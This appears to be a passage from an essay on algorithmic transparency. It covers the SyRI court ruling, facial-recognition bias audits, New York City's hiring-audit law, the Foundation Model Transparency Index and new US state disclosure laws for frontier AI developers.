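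Several civil society groups sued, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. The government told the court that the model was a simple decision tree and that inspectors had validated it, but the judges could not check either statement. They ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because its use was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" (The Hague District Court, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). They saw a risk that the model would link fraud with poverty or an immigrant background, and could not tell whether the government had dealt with that risk.

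Secrecy was one of several reasons the judges ruled against SyRI. They found it hard to imagine any kind of personal data that the system could not use, and no independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed so much data. However, they said that risk profiling was not unlawful in itself. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued.

The judges in *Loomis* had faced a similar problem and reached the opposite result. The defendant in that Wisconsin case had to show that a secret score had wronged him, and he couldn't. The Dutch government had to justify its intrusion into people's lives, so it lost when it couldn't show that its model was sound, even though the court in The Hague never found that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. Who bears the burden of proof may therefore matter as much as how much information is public.

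The judgment also partly supports the critics. The Hague District Court wrote that other legal safeguards might have made up for the lack of insight into the model, so the government did not necessarily have to publish it. The case also depended on organisations with the money and expertise to bring it. *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a "critical audience" of people who are interested in the information and able to question it. An organisation that shares all its code and documents is still not transparent if the relevant audience can't understand them.

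### Naming the companies

The follow-up to *Gender Shades* offers a rough test of what publicity can do. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the three products in August 2018, they added products from two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The results appeared in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| | First audit | August 2018 |
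|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos (not named) | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon (not named) | not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies improved and ended up ahead of the two others, Amazon and Kairos. But nobody had tested those two the first time, so they might have improved as well. With only five companies, the difference could also reflect how much each was already spending on the problem. The speed and size of the improvements still make it likely that the audit had some effect.

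The auditors never saw inside the products, but publishing the results was enough to embarrass firms that promoted their products as accurate. When Amazon disputed the second audit's methods, more than two dozen AI researchers signed a letter defending the audit and asking the company to stop selling the technology to the police. Outsiders could test these products because, unlike the bank's loan model, they were on sale to anyone.

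### New York City's hiring audits

New York City tried to make companies publish audit results themselves. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates about the tools.

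The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 32 of 80 women, the rates are 50% and 40%, and the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The city relied on applicants, journalists and existing discrimination law to address bad results.

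For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, under 5% in each case.

The other employers may have been exempt from the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, a phrase the city defined narrowly. An employer that treats a score as one factor among several may not have to publish anything, and employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. Wright and colleagues therefore could not tell which employers were exempt and which were ignoring the law. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

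For a second study, *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. They concluded that the law had failed to create a working system of audits, and blamed vague definitions, auditors' trouble getting data, and a "flawed transparency-driven theory of change".

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department mostly waited for complaints and had received only two. An applicant who sees no notice has no reason to suspect that a tool was involved, and so is unlikely to complain.

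This is strong evidence against relying on disclosure alone, but weaker evidence that disclosure is useless, because so little of it happened. Researchers would need a law that made most employers publish their audits before they could find out whether published audits change how employers behave.

### Scoring the AI companies

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure openness with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It scores companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. A company gets one point for sufficient disclosure on each of 100 questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest round. In that round, 34 questions were about what went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 were about the model and its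 risks, and 36 were about its use and effects. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Who prepared the reports | Researchers | Companies | Companies (7), researchers (6) |
| Questions | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

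Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* said that even the best scores in the first round were nothing to boast about. The average then rose by 21 points in seven months, but the method had changed. In 2023 researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 companies submitted reports, which could include information they hadn't published before. On average, each company disclosed something new on 16.6 questions, so the companies had become more open, at least on the subjects they knew the researchers would score.

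The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because much of it came from changes in which companies took part. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) scored between 14 and 32. The average for the nine companies that took part in both rounds fell by 6 points, from about 55 to about 49, compared with 17 points overall. The questions had also become stricter. Companies used to earn a point for a vague description of a model's abilities, but now they had to list the abilities they had specifically trained it to have.

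Mistral, a French company, lost 37 points, more than any other company. It had written its own report in 2024, but in 2025 it left this to the researchers, who could use only public information. Companies also tend to gain points by replying to the researchers, as discussions about the first draft raised scores by nearly 10 points on average.

Two changes are better evidence of a retreat from transparency than the average. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found that only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74%.

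The companies were most open where they had little to lose or where disclosure helped to protect them. All 13 published their terms of use and a log of changes to the model. Only four tested the model's risks before release and reported the results at release, and none adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the tests used to measure the model's abilities. A model trained on the test questions may look more capable than it is.

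A similar pattern appears in model cards, the short documents that developers publish alongside a model. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten of them with published ethical guidelines. All ten described the quality of the data, training or results, but none explained how the developers had protected the privacy of people in the data. Five of the ten came from a group that earlier researchers had singled out for praise.

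The three highest scorers in the 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks. This fits Kemper and Kolkman's argument, since these customers can read the information and switch to another supplier. Demand from business customers can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored 39.

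The index measures only what companies disclose. A company can even earn a point by saying that it doesn't know how much energy it used and naming the supplier that does. IBM's score of 95 therefore does not show that its models do less harm than anyone else's, or that anyone has used the information to make IBM change anything.

### What the largest developers must now publish

Three American states require the companies that build the most powerful models to disclose some information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments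 and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will see only an anonymised annual summary. The law requiring these reports also protects employees who report serious dangers.

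New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be covered.

These laws require a different kind of transparency from the kind Pasquale and Citron wanted for credit scores. Developers mainly have to disclose their own safety rules, and California can fine them for breaking those rules or lying about them. They do not have to publish their code or explain any particular output. A company can still weaken its rules if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws therefore do more to hold companies accountable for secretly breaking their rules than for openly weakening them.

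Much of the most useful information will also go only to officials. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 organisations and found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. It warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour confidential disclosure. Citron and Pasquale had accepted confidential review of secret formulas, and companies may well report more frankly to officials if they know that rivals won't read the reports. But a confidential report can make a company accountable only if the officials who receive it have the skill and power to respond.

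Illinois has gone further. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. It is the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). New York City's employers could avoid an audit by deciding that their tools fell outside the law. The few developers that Illinois covers will find that harder, since their size and models are well known. But developers still write their own safety frameworks, so a company that promised very little could get a perfect result from an audit that only compares its conduct with its framework.
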